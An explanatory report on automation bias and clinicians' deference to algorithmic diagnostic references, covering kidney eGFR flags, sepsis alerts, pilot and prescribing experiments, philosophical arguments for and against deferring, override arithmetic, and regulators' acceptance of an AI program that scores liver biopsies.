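# Automation bias and deference to algorithmic diagnostic reference standards in clinical practice

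## What a diagnostic reference standard is and how a machine's output becomes one

Clinicians increasingly make diagnoses using machine-produced scores, equations and image readings that a medical body or government has told them to use. This raises the questions of whether clinicians adopt the machine's answer in place of their own judgement, and whether patients are better or worse off when they do. Patients may benefit from a clinician's deference if the machine is right more often than she is. Both questions arise with an ordinary kidney test.

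A doctor orders a blood test for an 80-year-old woman. The laboratory measures her creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys clear, and finds 1.00 mg/dL. A computer then puts that number, her age and her sex into a reference equation (a formula that estimates a quantity, or its normal value, from data on a reference population) and reports an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, of 57. The eGFR estimates how many millilitres of fluid her kidneys filter in a minute, adjusted for body size. KDIGO (2024), an international body that writes guidelines on kidney disease, advises laboratories to flag every adult value below 60 as low, so the laboratory flags hers. With the same creatinine, her eGFR would have been 69 at age 50 and 83 at age 20, and neither result would have been flagged.

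These values come from *National Kidney Foundation Laboratory Engagement Working Group Recommendations for Implementing the CKD-EPI* (Miller, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022), a guide for laboratories that were changing equations. The guide also reports that 80% to 90% of eGFRs fall within 30% of the directly measured rate. An estimate of 57 therefore usually means a true rate between about 44 and 81, but for one or two patients in ten the error is larger. KDIGO acknowledges this imprecision and advises doctors who see a low value to repeat the test, not to assume from one result that the disease is chronic, and to look for proof that it has lasted at least three months.

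A doctor may receive an eGFR result without having asked for it. On its web page *Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations*, NIDDK, the US government's kidney institute, advises laboratories to report eGFR whenever they measure creatinine, even if the computer system cannot tell whether the estimate suits the patient. The care team is responsible for judging that. By 2012 at least six US states required automatic reporting, and in a 2019 survey of 6,200 laboratories 92% reported eGFR. According to Miller and colleagues, 23% used an equation that does not suit the way laboratories now standardise creatinine. A doctor could not have learned this from the flag itself. In *Laboratory diagnostics of chronic kidney disease in Serbia*, Lukić and Mrdaković found that automatic reporting is still not universal there.

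### Reference standards, official references and ground truth

*STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition in question. Researchers judge other tests against it. A reference standard may still make errors, whereas a gold standard would make none.

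By that definition, the reference standard for kidney filtration is direct measurement. Staff give the patient a marker substance and track how fast the kidneys clear it, usually with repeated blood samples. This is slow and costly, and only certain centres offer it. The eGFR is a substitute for direct measurement. It is an official reference, meaning a score, equation, threshold or database that a medical body or government recommends or requires clinicians to use. Unlike a reference standard, which is chosen because it is the most accurate method available, an official reference may be chosen partly because it is cheap, quick and uniform, which are respectable reasons.

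Most patients never have their filtration measured directly, so in practice they have the disease if the estimate stays below 60 for three months. Smith, Schneider and colleagues (2012), in *Clinician's use of automated reports of estimated glomerular filtration rate*, interviewed 19 primary care clinicians at a US health plan about six years after its laboratories began printing the value. One family doctor recalled that fifty or a hundred patients who had seemed normal suddenly had stage 3 kidney disease. The doctor accepted the new label: "if that's the definition, then that's the definition, and it's real".

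Developers of medical AI use the term "ground truth" for the labels they treat as correct when they train or test an algorithm. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021) treat ground truth and reference standard as equivalent, and add that opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators determine what counts as one. For many conditions, developers have little besides expert opinion to rely on. No blood test measures how severe the changes on an X-ray are, and no hospital would biopsy everyone whose scan looks clear, so developers ask several experts to read the images and use the agreed answer as ground truth.

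An algorithm that scores well against expert labels has learned to reproduce the experts' judgments, including any errors they share. Chen and colleagues accept a proxy as a reference standard if it closely tracks the patient's clinical outcome. Developers who use a weaker proxy should report only agreement with a comparison method, not accuracy.

Developers can also choose the wrong label without clinicians knowing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an audit of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had used past health spending as the label for illness. The algorithm predicted spending accurately, but hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients who are equally ill, so it passed many of them over. When the auditors simulated using a direct measure of illness instead, the share of Black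 patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### Four roles for a machine's output

A machine's output can be advice that supplements the clinician's own reading. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks or scores suspected abnormalities on medical images. In colonoscopy, it highlights possible polyps while the endoscopist watches the same picture, so the endoscopist can check a mark with a glance.

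A machine's output can be a value that the laboratory prints by default, such as eGFR, which appears next to the creatinine result used to calculate it. Clinicians see the number without consulting the machine.

A reference standard can be a threshold score that triggers action, above or below which a patient counts as having, or possibly having, a condition. The Epic Sepsis Model is a commercial program that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who then evaluated it across 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been using it without recognising these failures. As Sánchez points out, they see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a program performs across a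 population.

A machine can also take the human reader's place. In a trial with 900 diabetic patients, an autonomous system checked images for retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes causes, and no specialist read them at the point of care. Software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis can fill the same role.

One output may have more than one role. An eGFR of 59, for example, is both a measurement and an alert, whereas an eGFR of 61 is only a measurement. The role matters greatly for safety because it determines who can catch a mistake. The endoscopist can immediately look again, but a patient whom the autonomous eye test wrongly clears may go home without anyone having seen the image.

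### Sensitivity and specificity

Researchers usually state a test's accuracy as two percentages. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test detects, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The eye system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. Suppose that 1,000 people with diabetes take the test and that 100 of them have retinopathy (the 100 is invented, to keep the sums easy):

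| | Retinopathy | No retinopathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine says yes | 87 | 84 | 171 |
| Machine says no | 13 | 816 | 829 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The machine's sensitivity is 87 out of 100, and its specificity is 816 out of 900, or about 91%. Of the 171 people with a positive result, 87 have the disease, which is about half. If 20 people in the thousand had retinopathy instead of 100, about one positive in six would be right, with the same sensitivity and specificity. A clinician who takes "91% specificity" to mean that a positive result is 91% certain would therefore greatly overestimate the chance that the patient has the disease.

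Cohen and colleagues explain that a triage test meant to rule disease out needs very high sensitivity, while a test meant to rule disease in needs very high specificity. Sensitivity and specificity also vary with the setting and the kind of patients tested. According to the *STARD 2015* statement, they can also change when researchers define the reference standard differently. A machine's published accuracy therefore holds for a particular group of patients and a particular definition of the reference standard.

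### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without properly weighing other available evidence. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a machine's wrong advice. For example, a bodybuilder's muscles release a lot of creatinine, so an equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine puts his too low. A doctor who can see the man's build but still cuts his drug dose because the result was flagged as low has made a commission error. Automation bias can also lead to an omission error, which is missing something because the machine did not flag it. A patient with a muscle-wasting disease makes little creatinine, so the estimate can look healthy and go unflagged while the kidneys fail. KDIGO lists both groups among those whose creatinine estimates are unreliable.

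The term "automation bias" comes from aviation, where computers had taken over tasks such as planning fuel-efficient routes and detecting faults. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, already discussed countermeasures. In a study that put professional pilots through flights with automation failures, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful checking. Later writers mostly use it for the tendency behind the errors, as this report does.

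*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that separates the effect of the machine from plain inattention. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge moving into a red zone. Half had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Skitka had told the students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

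Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They did this even though they thought the aid was fallible, guessing that its instructions were about 82% accurate when the true figure was 94%. They still did better over the whole session, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. The aid caused a new kind of mistake but improved the total, so both measures are needed to judge its effect.

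Medicine is harder to study this way because it has few gauges that are always right, but the same pattern has appeared there. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct software alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%, compared with no alerts. Participants both missed errors when the software gave no alert and acted on false alarms. Alberdi et al. (2009), who drew on a health care case, warn against calling such results "over-reliance", because the word suggests a fault of attitude that training would cure, when several different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

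Automation complacency and anchoring are related but distinct terms. Automation complacency is reduced checking, which the US health research agency AHRQ describes as poor monitoring of an automated system, especially one that seldom fails. It concerns vigilance over time, and a clinician's complacency may have no consequences for months if the machine makes no mistakes. Anchoring is sticking too closely to the first answer one meets, which can come from a machine, a referral letter or the clinician's own first hunch.

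Deference means adopting the machine's answer in place of one's own judgement, whether or not that is wise. A doctor who knows that an equation is more accurate than her own estimate, and has no reason to think this patient unusual, may be right to defer. Automation bias is deferring without weighing such considerations. Most of the 19 clinicians Smith and colleagues interviewed deferred only in part. Fifteen used both the eGFR and the plain creatinine, three relied on the eGFR and one relied on creatinine.

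Compliance is following the machine's result because a rule, payment or workflow requires it, whether or not one believes it. The same health plan ran a dashboard that listed gaps in each patient's care, including kidney disease. One doctor might defer to the machine, entering "stage 3 kidney disease" because he believes the number. A colleague might only comply, entering the same words to clear the dashboard while privately thinking that the patient's kidneys are normal for her age. Their records would be identical, but better teaching about the equation might change what the first doctor does and would have no effect on the second.

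### What each kind of evidence can show

Guidelines and laws set out what clinicians are meant to do, but not whether they do it. Validation studies test a machine against a reference standard to measure how often it errs. One can use their results to work out what would happen to patients if everyone followed the machine blindly, but the studies usually don't involve clinicians using it.

Experiments can show deference directly. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of images or traces, usually with and without machine help. Other experiments use written cases and a large language model (LLM), an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and drafts diagnoses in ordinary language. The experimenter knows the right answer and plants the wrong advice, so a change of mind has a clear cause. These experiments don't measure how often clinicians would defer in a clinic. In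 one mammography experiment that Sánchez discusses, the suggestion was wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than with systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answer.

Records from routine care involve real patients and consequences. They show what clinicians did after a wrong result but rarely why, so researchers cannot use them to distinguish deference from compliance.

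Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence on whether patients benefit, though many measure only an intermediate result. The colonoscopy trials, for instance, counted growths found and did not measure cancers prevented. An average benefit can also hide the patients whose clinician followed a machine's mistake. Deskilling is the loss of ability to do a task unaided after working with a machine that helps with it. Evidence on it comes mainly from comparisons before and after a machine was introduced, and other things may have changed in the same months.

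Interviews, surveys and mock juries are the way to learn about motives and pressure, but they record only what people say, and only from those who agree to take part. Smith and colleagues emailed 89 clinicians to get 19 interviews, and those who replied may well have liked the new number more than those who didn't.

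## Theories of why clinicians defer, and when they should

A doctor who accepts a flagged eGFR without questioning it may be busy, or she may have learned over the years that the laboratory is usually right. She may also work in a clinic whose referral rules, drug doses and disease register all depend on that number, so disagreeing with it makes work for other people. Psychologists have mostly studied attention and trust, while sociologists have studied how people come to build their work around a shared rule. Neither kind of research can settle whether she should accept the number. Philosophers have addressed that question, and simple arithmetic helps answer it.

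### Attention, workload and trust

Checking a machine takes effort, and Skitka and her colleagues traced automation bias to people's general habit of giving a decision as little thought as it seems to need. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper that draws on the experiments, calls this the cognitive-heuristic account. On this account, a clinician may stop examining a scan once she sees the machine's mark, even if she doesn't have a high opinion of the machine.

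Workload makes deference more likely. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the experimental literature, found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention, as when a doctor is dictating a letter while results arrive. But workload can't be the whole explanation. A later review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, found automation bias even among people with only one task, such as reading a heart trace that a computer had already interpreted.

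Parasuraman and Manzey also blame overtrust, or trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants. Some of that trust comes from reputation. In an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human one. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, participants trusted it more, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had. The rest of the trust comes from experience, because a clinician who has checked fifty correct outputs has reasonably learned that checking is mostly wasted time.

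Automation bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. It also tends to be stronger when the machine doesn't indicate how certain it is in each case. People can also defer too little, avoiding an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake even though it outperforms them. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

### Why a standard is hard to ignore

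Sociologists study how people other than the clinician use a diagnostic number. Timmermans and Epstein (2010), in *A World of Standards but not a Standard World*, follow Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, two scholars of classification, in defining standardisation as making things uniform across times and places through agreed rules. These rules usually link several workplaces and have the backing of a professional body or a state.

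Timmermans and Epstein sort standards into four types, and kidney testing has examples of each. Design standards specify the properties of tools, such as the calibration of the creatinine test. Terminological standards fix meanings, so that "stage 3 kidney disease" means the same thing in different hospitals. Performance standards set required results, such as how close an estimated filtration rate should come to the measured rate. Procedural standards specify steps, such as repeating a test that gives a low result before making a diagnosis.

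Because of these rules, a kidney specialist in another city can read "eGFR 57" and know what it means without meeting the patient. A pharmacist can adjust a dose from it, and a health service can count its kidney patients. If the family doctor writes down her own estimate instead, each of them has to ask her why. Bowker and Star use the word "inertia" to describe how people stop noticing standards, and how changing or ignoring them becomes slow and difficult.

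A standard also shifts authority from the individual expert to the rule. Jovchevski and colleagues describe workplaces where staff must write a long justification whenever they depart from a system's recommendation, so the output becomes the default and human judgement has to be defended. They give the example of NarxCare, an American system that guides the prescribing of controlled drugs, where a doctor who departs from the recommendations may be flagged as an overprescriber. A doctor who follows them to avoid being flagged is complying, but after some years she may stop forming her own opinion.

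The sociologists argue that clinicians adapt standards rather than obey them mechanically. Timmermans and Berg (1997) studied protocols for cancer treatment and cardiopulmonary resuscitation, and found that both worked through the efforts of many people, who changed them to fit their own work. They called the result "local universality". Timmermans and Berg's *The Gold Standard* argues that standards redefine professional autonomy rather than simply reduce it. The family doctors who kept reading the plain creatinine alongside the new eGFR did something similar.

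Why clinicians defer affects which remedies will work and which studies can detect the cause. A clearer display may help a distracted doctor, but it won't help one who defers because disagreeing means twenty minutes of paperwork. Reader studies remove nearly all of that paperwork and the need to coordinate with pharmacists and specialists, so they can show the effects of attention and trust but will tend to miss the pressure that comes from coordination.

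### Weak and strong automation bias

Suppose software classifies a lung nodule, a small spot on a scan, as benign. One radiologist accepts the classification without examining the nodule. Another examines it, sees the irregular, spiky edges that often mean cancer, and knows that the patient has smoked heavily. This second radiologist judges that the nodule is probably not benign, but defers to the software and discharges the patient.

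Jovchevski and colleagues call the first radiologist's mistake weak automation bias, which means following a machine without looking at available evidence against it. The second radiologist shows strong automation bias because she has seen that evidence and follows the machine anyway. Both kinds require that someone with the clinician's training could recognise the evidence with reasonable effort, so a radiologist whose employer gives her ten seconds per scan does not count as biased for missing the spiky edges.

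Strong bias is harder to believe in than weak bias, so it needs some proof. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the experts gave up their own assessment for a contradictory AI recommendation. The switch improved accuracy in 29 cases and replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assisted estimates. Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

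The experiment did not control for confidence, so the pathologists may have been unsure of themselves and sensibly deferred to a system that had served them well. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well calibrated only when it matches what the machine can do, however confident the user is in her own ability. They give the example of a loan officer who is only mildly confident that an applicant is creditworthy and defers to a scoring system, although he knows that its data include too few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's. His low confidence does not excuse him for ignoring this specific reason to distrust the score.

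They also cite Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, in which players first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who concluded that the partner very likely would not, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advised to by a source labelled as an AI. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. This is better evidence of strong bias than the pathology experiment, since the players had already reached a firm view. But they were playing a game with strangers, and no patient's health was at stake.

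#### The moral argument

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that weak bias in a dangerous setting is a form of negligence. Their case against strong bias has two parts, and the first concerns the clinician's autonomy. A person governs her own actions when they follow from her own beliefs, and a radiologist who defers to the machine by discharging a patient she thinks has cancer is acting against hers. They concede that this argument covers only a confident radiologist, because an unsure one who trusts the machine more than herself may be acting consistently with her beliefs. But if her trust never falls, however many of the machine's errors she sees, they would question whether she can still revise her beliefs. They add that workplaces that punish disagreement can weaken a clinician's sense that she is entitled to decide at all.

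The other part concerns the patient. Hospitals keep a human in the process so that someone treats the machine's output as a suggestion that evidence can override. A clinician who says "I saw signs of cancer, but the system is usually right" is giving a reason about the system rather than the patient, and on this view that is not enough when a life is at stake. The resulting error is, on the same view, morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous machine, because the clinician was there to exercise judgement and did not.

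This argument is persuasive when the radiologist is sure and defers anyway, but less so when she is in doubt. If the patient resembles those on whom the system is usually right, its record does bear on this patient, because it makes a benign nodule more probable. She should compare that probability with what the spiky edges suggest, and she might then follow the system without any bias. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly where a system reliably does much better than people at tasks they can't check.

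### The argument that clinicians ought to defer

Some philosophers go further and argue that a clinician has a duty to follow a sufficiently good machine. The argument in Bjerring and Busch's *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making* runs roughly as follows:

1. In some area of diagnosis, an AI system is more accurate and reliable than the clinician and draws on more of the relevant knowledge.
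2. The clinician knows this.
3. Anyone who knows of a source that is better than she is in these respects should treat it as an expert and bring her verdict into line with it.
4. Nothing in the case at hand overrides that obligation.
5. Therefore the clinician ought to adopt the system's verdict.

An analogy supports the third premise. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and makes fewer mistakes. If a machine is better than the specialist in every way that she is better than the general practitioner, it takes over her role as the expert.

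The first premise is an assumption about future systems, though Bjerring and Busch think current results make it plausible. In one study of retinal scans, an AI system made wrong referral decisions in 5.5% of cases, and the two best specialists in 6.7% and 6.8%. The gap shrank considerably when clinicians could also read the patient's history and notes, as they would at work. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors have since made a bolder claim in JAMA, that language models already surpass physicians at several tasks, including diagnosis. They acknowledged that most of the evidence comes from simulated examinations. One of the four runs an AI health company, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI.

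Bjerring and Busch allow that practical know-how, or a patient's right to refuse AI, might excuse a clinician from the duty to defer. They also argue that deferring to an inscrutable AI system conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and decide together.

"Adopt the verdict" can be read in two ways. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites the philosopher Arnon Keren, who holds that an epistemic authority (a source with authority over what others should believe) gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. On this reading, the radiologist would have to disregard the spiky edges. On a milder reading, she would give the machine's answer a lot of weight but still count the edges as evidence. The premises support only the milder reading, since a good average record justifies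 giving the answer a lot of weight but doesn't justify disregarding everything else.

### Opacity, unusual patients and responsibility

Many of the most accurate systems are neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples and whose calculations no human can follow. Critics object that a doctor cannot justifiably believe a diagnosis when nobody can say how the system reached it. Developers sometimes respond by adding a second program that shows which features of the image drove the result. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that the doctor must then trust the second program, which may be just as obscure. They argue that reliability, established from outside the algorithm, can justify belief even if nobody can follow the algorithm's calculations. They add that a justified belief about the diagnosis does not by itself justify a treatment,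 because doctor and patient still have to work out what is desirable.

That seems a good answer to the objection as critics usually put it. But opacity also does harm by hiding the exceptions. A doctor can correct an eGFR for a bodybuilder because she knows why his muscles distort it. She has no similar way to tell which patients' X-rays a neural network will misread.

Another objection concerns those patients. Suppose an algorithm is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but 100 of the patients belong to a group that was rare in its training data. It could be right for 846 of the other 900 patients (94%) and only 54 of these 100. A clinician who is right 80% of the time in every group is less accurate than the algorithm overall but much more accurate for this group. The first premise is then false for these patients, and a clinician who knows this has no duty to defer. Usually she won't know, because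 developers often report only the overall figure.

The patient may also tell the clinician something that the system cannot use. Pozzi and colleagues imagine a stable 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A well-validated system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The clinician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient, who has had bad experiences with these drugs and is afraid of bleeding. Guidelines allow either choice. The two recommendations rest on different information, and Dr Parker might prescribe a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the system had proposed. This hypothetical case concerns treatment, where values matter as well as facts. It is less relevant to questions such as whether a clot is present, where Bjerring and Busch's argument is strongest.

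Giving a clinician's opinion less weight than a machine's does not necessarily wrong her. Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that when a validated tool is more accurate, discounting her view may simply reflect the evidence. Anyone who attributes the discounting to prejudice has to show that prejudice is involved.

One objection to deference is that clinicians are responsible to their patients in a way that machines cannot be. Pozzi and colleagues describe Kempt and Nagel's proposal to require a second doctor's opinion whenever doctor and machine disagree. Kempt and Nagel argue that two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which a doctor and a machine cannot do. Pozzi and colleagues reply that a patient with a clot may not have time to wait, and that the second doctor may recommend yet another treatment.

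A doctor can be responsible for a decision without redoing the machine's work. General practitioners answer for decisions based on radiologists' reports that they could not have written, but they can ring the radiologist to ask about a doubtful finding. A clinician who relies on a machine cannot question it in this way, so she has to know how it performs on patients like hers and be able to tell the patient why she relied on it. She may also fear that a court will blame her for departing from the machine's result, but that fear is not evidence about the diagnosis.

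### A thousand disagreements and agreements

Whether a clinician should overrule a more accurate algorithm depends on how well she can spot its mistakes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the diagnosis has two possible answers, and the algorithm is right in 90% of cases and the clinician in 80%. Their errors are independent, so a case that is hard for one is no harder than average for the other. The clinician forms her opinion before she sees the algorithm's output.

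| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Algorithm wrong | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The clinician and the algorithm disagree in 260 cases, and the algorithm is right in 180 of them, or 69%. If the clinician knows only that they disagree, she should follow the algorithm. Always doing so gives 900 correct diagnoses, compared with 800 if she always follows her own opinion. But it also misdiagnoses 80 patients whom she would have diagnosed correctly if she had never seen the output.

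She can rescue some of them by overriding selectively. Each time she correctly overrides the algorithm she gains one diagnosis, and each time she wrongly overrides it she loses one:

| What the clinician does when they disagree | Correct overrides (of 80) | Wrong overrides (of 180) | Correct diagnoses (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Always overrides | 80 | 180 | 800 |
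| Overrides half at random | 40 | 90 | 850 |
| Spots three-quarters of its errors, with many false alarms | 60 | 60 | 900 |
| Spots half of its errors, with few false alarms | 40 | 20 | 920 |
| Spots every error, with no false alarms | 80 | 0 | 980 |

Overriding the algorithm helps only if the clinician is right more than half the time when she does it. Since the algorithm is right 180 times and wrong 80 times, whatever prompts her to override must be more than 2.25 times as common among its errors as among its correct answers. If she catches half of the 80 errors, she must overrule fewer than 40 of the 180 correct outputs, or 22%, for overriding to help. Knowing that the patient has a muscle-wasting disease when the output is a creatinine-based eGFR very probably meets that standard, though a vague feeling that this patient is different probably doesn't.

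The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally harmful, and both assumptions are doubtful. Errors are seldom fully independent, and an algorithm trained on experts' labels is likely to repeat the experts' errors. In the extreme case, where the clinician makes all 100 of the algorithm's errors as well as her own, they disagree in only 100 cases and she is wrong in all of them. Errors also differ in harm. If missing a disease does four times as much harm as a false alarm, investigation is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease exceeds one in five. A clinician who suspects disease where the algorithm finds none might then be right to investigate even if, as in the example, she has only a 31% chance of being correct. Her chance would be lower if the disease were rare.

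Some evidence suggests that people fall short of the required skill. Medical Economics reports that Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining humans and AI improved results where humans alone outperformed the AI. Where the AI alone was better, adding a human made performance significantly worse than the AI's alone. In the table's terms, people in these latter experiments either overrode too often or picked the wrong cases to override. Algorithm aversion may be part of the reason, since it appears to be strongest among highly trained experts. The pooled result is an average, though, so it doesn't rule out that clinicians who know a machine's particular weaknesses could do better.

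### One algorithm in every clinic

When an official reference puts the same algorithm in every clinic, clinicians who defer to it all repeat its errors. The algorithm might, for example, always misdiagnose a type of patient whom 80% of clinicians would diagnose correctly. If 1,000 clinicians each see one such patient, 200 patients are misdiagnosed when the clinicians trust their own judgment, and all 1,000 are when the clinicians defer.

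A second opinion also loses much of its value when both clinicians defer to the same algorithm. Two clinicians who are each wrong 20% of the time, with independent errors, would both be wrong in 4% of cases. If they instead feed the same data into an algorithm that is 90% accurate and defer to it, both will be wrong in 10% of cases, and the second result will look like confirmation of the first. Two different, equally accurate algorithms with independent errors would both be wrong in only 1%. The uniformity that makes a standard useful to the pharmacist and the distant specialist therefore removes a safeguard that patients had when their doctors disagreed. The real loss is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because doctors who trained from the same textbooks also share errors.

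A shared error has the advantage that it can be corrected everywhere at once, but somebody must notice it first. If clinicians in every clinic defer, their records will agree with the algorithm, and its mistakes will look like ordinary diagnoses until a researcher compares them with a reference standard or with the patients' later outcomes.

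## How official bodies have endorsed machine readings: liver biopsies and tuberculosis X-rays

Before an official body lets one algorithm read images for many hospitals, it needs a reference standard for checking the algorithm's readings. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have accepted an algorithm that scores liver biopsies in drug trials, after its developer compared it with expert pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue. The World Health Organization (WHO) has accepted algorithms that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and could compare their readings with laboratory tests for the bacteria. A pathologist still looks at every biopsy, but a tuberculosis programme may use an algorithm to read X-rays that no doctor sees.

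### A program that scores liver biopsies

Metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), until recently called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. In drug trials for MASH, pathologists score four features in liver biopsies taken before and after treatment. Steatosis (fat) and lobular inflammation each get 0 to 3 points, ballooning (the swelling of damaged liver cells) gets 0 to 2, and fibrosis (scarring) is staged from 0 to 4. Trials usually admit patients who have certain fibrosis stages and a total of at least 4 points for the other three features, with at least one point for each. Many trials count a drop of one fibrosis stage as a success for the drug. A difference of one point or stage can therefore determine whether a patient joins a trial and whether the treatment seems to have worked.

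Pathologists often differ by a point when they score the same liver biopsy. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) cites a study of 678 biopsies in which pairs of pathologists gave the same fibrosis stage about 51% of the time. Training has not solved the problem, and pathologists often give the same slide a different score the second time they read it.

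PathAI, a company in Boston, built a program called AIM-NASH to make the scores more consistent. According to PathAI (2025), the program is now called AIM-MASH, to match the disease's new name. The company first had 76 pathologists make 116,346 annotations marking features on digital images of biopsies. It used these to train neural networks that label each pixel as a feature such as fat or scar tissue. It then trained further networks to turn the labelled images into scores, using the scores of ten expert liver pathologists as the right answers.

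Some of the ten pathologists scored more severely than others. The networks estimated each pathologist's tendency during training, and the finished program leaves those tendencies out, so its scores are close to what the group would give without them. The program still repeats any mistake that all ten make.

### How the program did on each feature

PathAI's main test used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two panels of expert liver pathologists set the ground truth, with two experts on each panel and about half of the slides going to each. When the two experts disagreed, a third broke the tie without knowing what they had disagreed about. PathAI chose these experts partly for their earlier work for the company. Eight pathologists then scored the biopsies unaided, with at least three reading each biopsy. Six pathologists scored them with AIM-NASH.

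The results are weighted kappas, which measure agreement: 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Large disagreements lower a weighted kappa more than small ones do.

| Agreement with the panel | Unaided pathologist | Pathologist with AIM-NASH | AIM-NASH alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 |
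| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 |

AIM-NASH brought pathologists clearly closer to the panel on inflammation and ballooning, which experts find hardest to score, but made almost no difference on steatosis and fibrosis. For all four features, PathAI met its own target of doing no more than 0.1 worse than unaided readers.

The program also did about as well alone as with a pathologist checking it. The largest gain from the check was 0.017, for fibrosis, and part of that may come from poor slides that the pathologists declined to score.

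The average for fibrosis hides a weakness at stage 1, where the panel placed 170 biopsies. PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, its second set of answers to EMA, reports that pathologists using AIM-NASH agreed with the panel on 34.7% of these biopsies, compared with 60.0% for unaided pathologists. Those using AIM-NASH scored 34 of the biopsies as stage 0 and 77 as stage 2 or 3. At stage 3, however, they agreed with the panel on 79.4% of biopsies, compared with 66.7% for unaided pathologists.

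Many trials admit only patients at stages 2 and 3, so these shifts affect who is admitted. The panel found 943 such biopsies and the pathologists with AIM-NASH found 944, but PathAI's detailed figures imply that only 804 were on both lists. The assisted pathologists would have admitted 140 patients whom the panel would have excluded, and excluded 139 whom it would have admitted. Unaided pathologists agreed with the panel slightly less well on this question, with a kappa of 0.523 against 0.565, so the program did not make selection worse overall. However, every trial that uses it will tend to make the same substitutions of patients. EMA thought it debatable whether the errors at stages 1 and 3 were due to chance or a lasting property of the program.

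### The pathologist who accepts or rejects the score

Under EMA's terms, one central pathologist confirms that the sample is good enough, looks for signs of other diseases, and accepts or rejects each of AIM-NASH's four scores. FDA (2025) describes the pathologists as fully responsible for the final interpretation.

The pathologist has limited power to reject the machine's score. If her own score is within one point of the machine's, she records agreement and the machine's score stands. If the scores differ by two points or more, the slide goes to a second pathologist. If the two pathologists can't agree, the first pathologist's score is final. The first pathologist may also reject a slide because of its quality or because she sees another disease. The two-point rule is meant to stop pathologists' personal habits from influencing the scores again.

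In PathAI's test, pathologists differed from the machine by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on which of four features they were scoring. They differed by two points in between 0.27% of cases (for steatosis) and 1.83% (for fibrosis). The rule treats a one-point difference as agreement, so the one-point disagreements had no effect, even though a trial may count a one-stage fall in fibrosis as evidence that a drug works.

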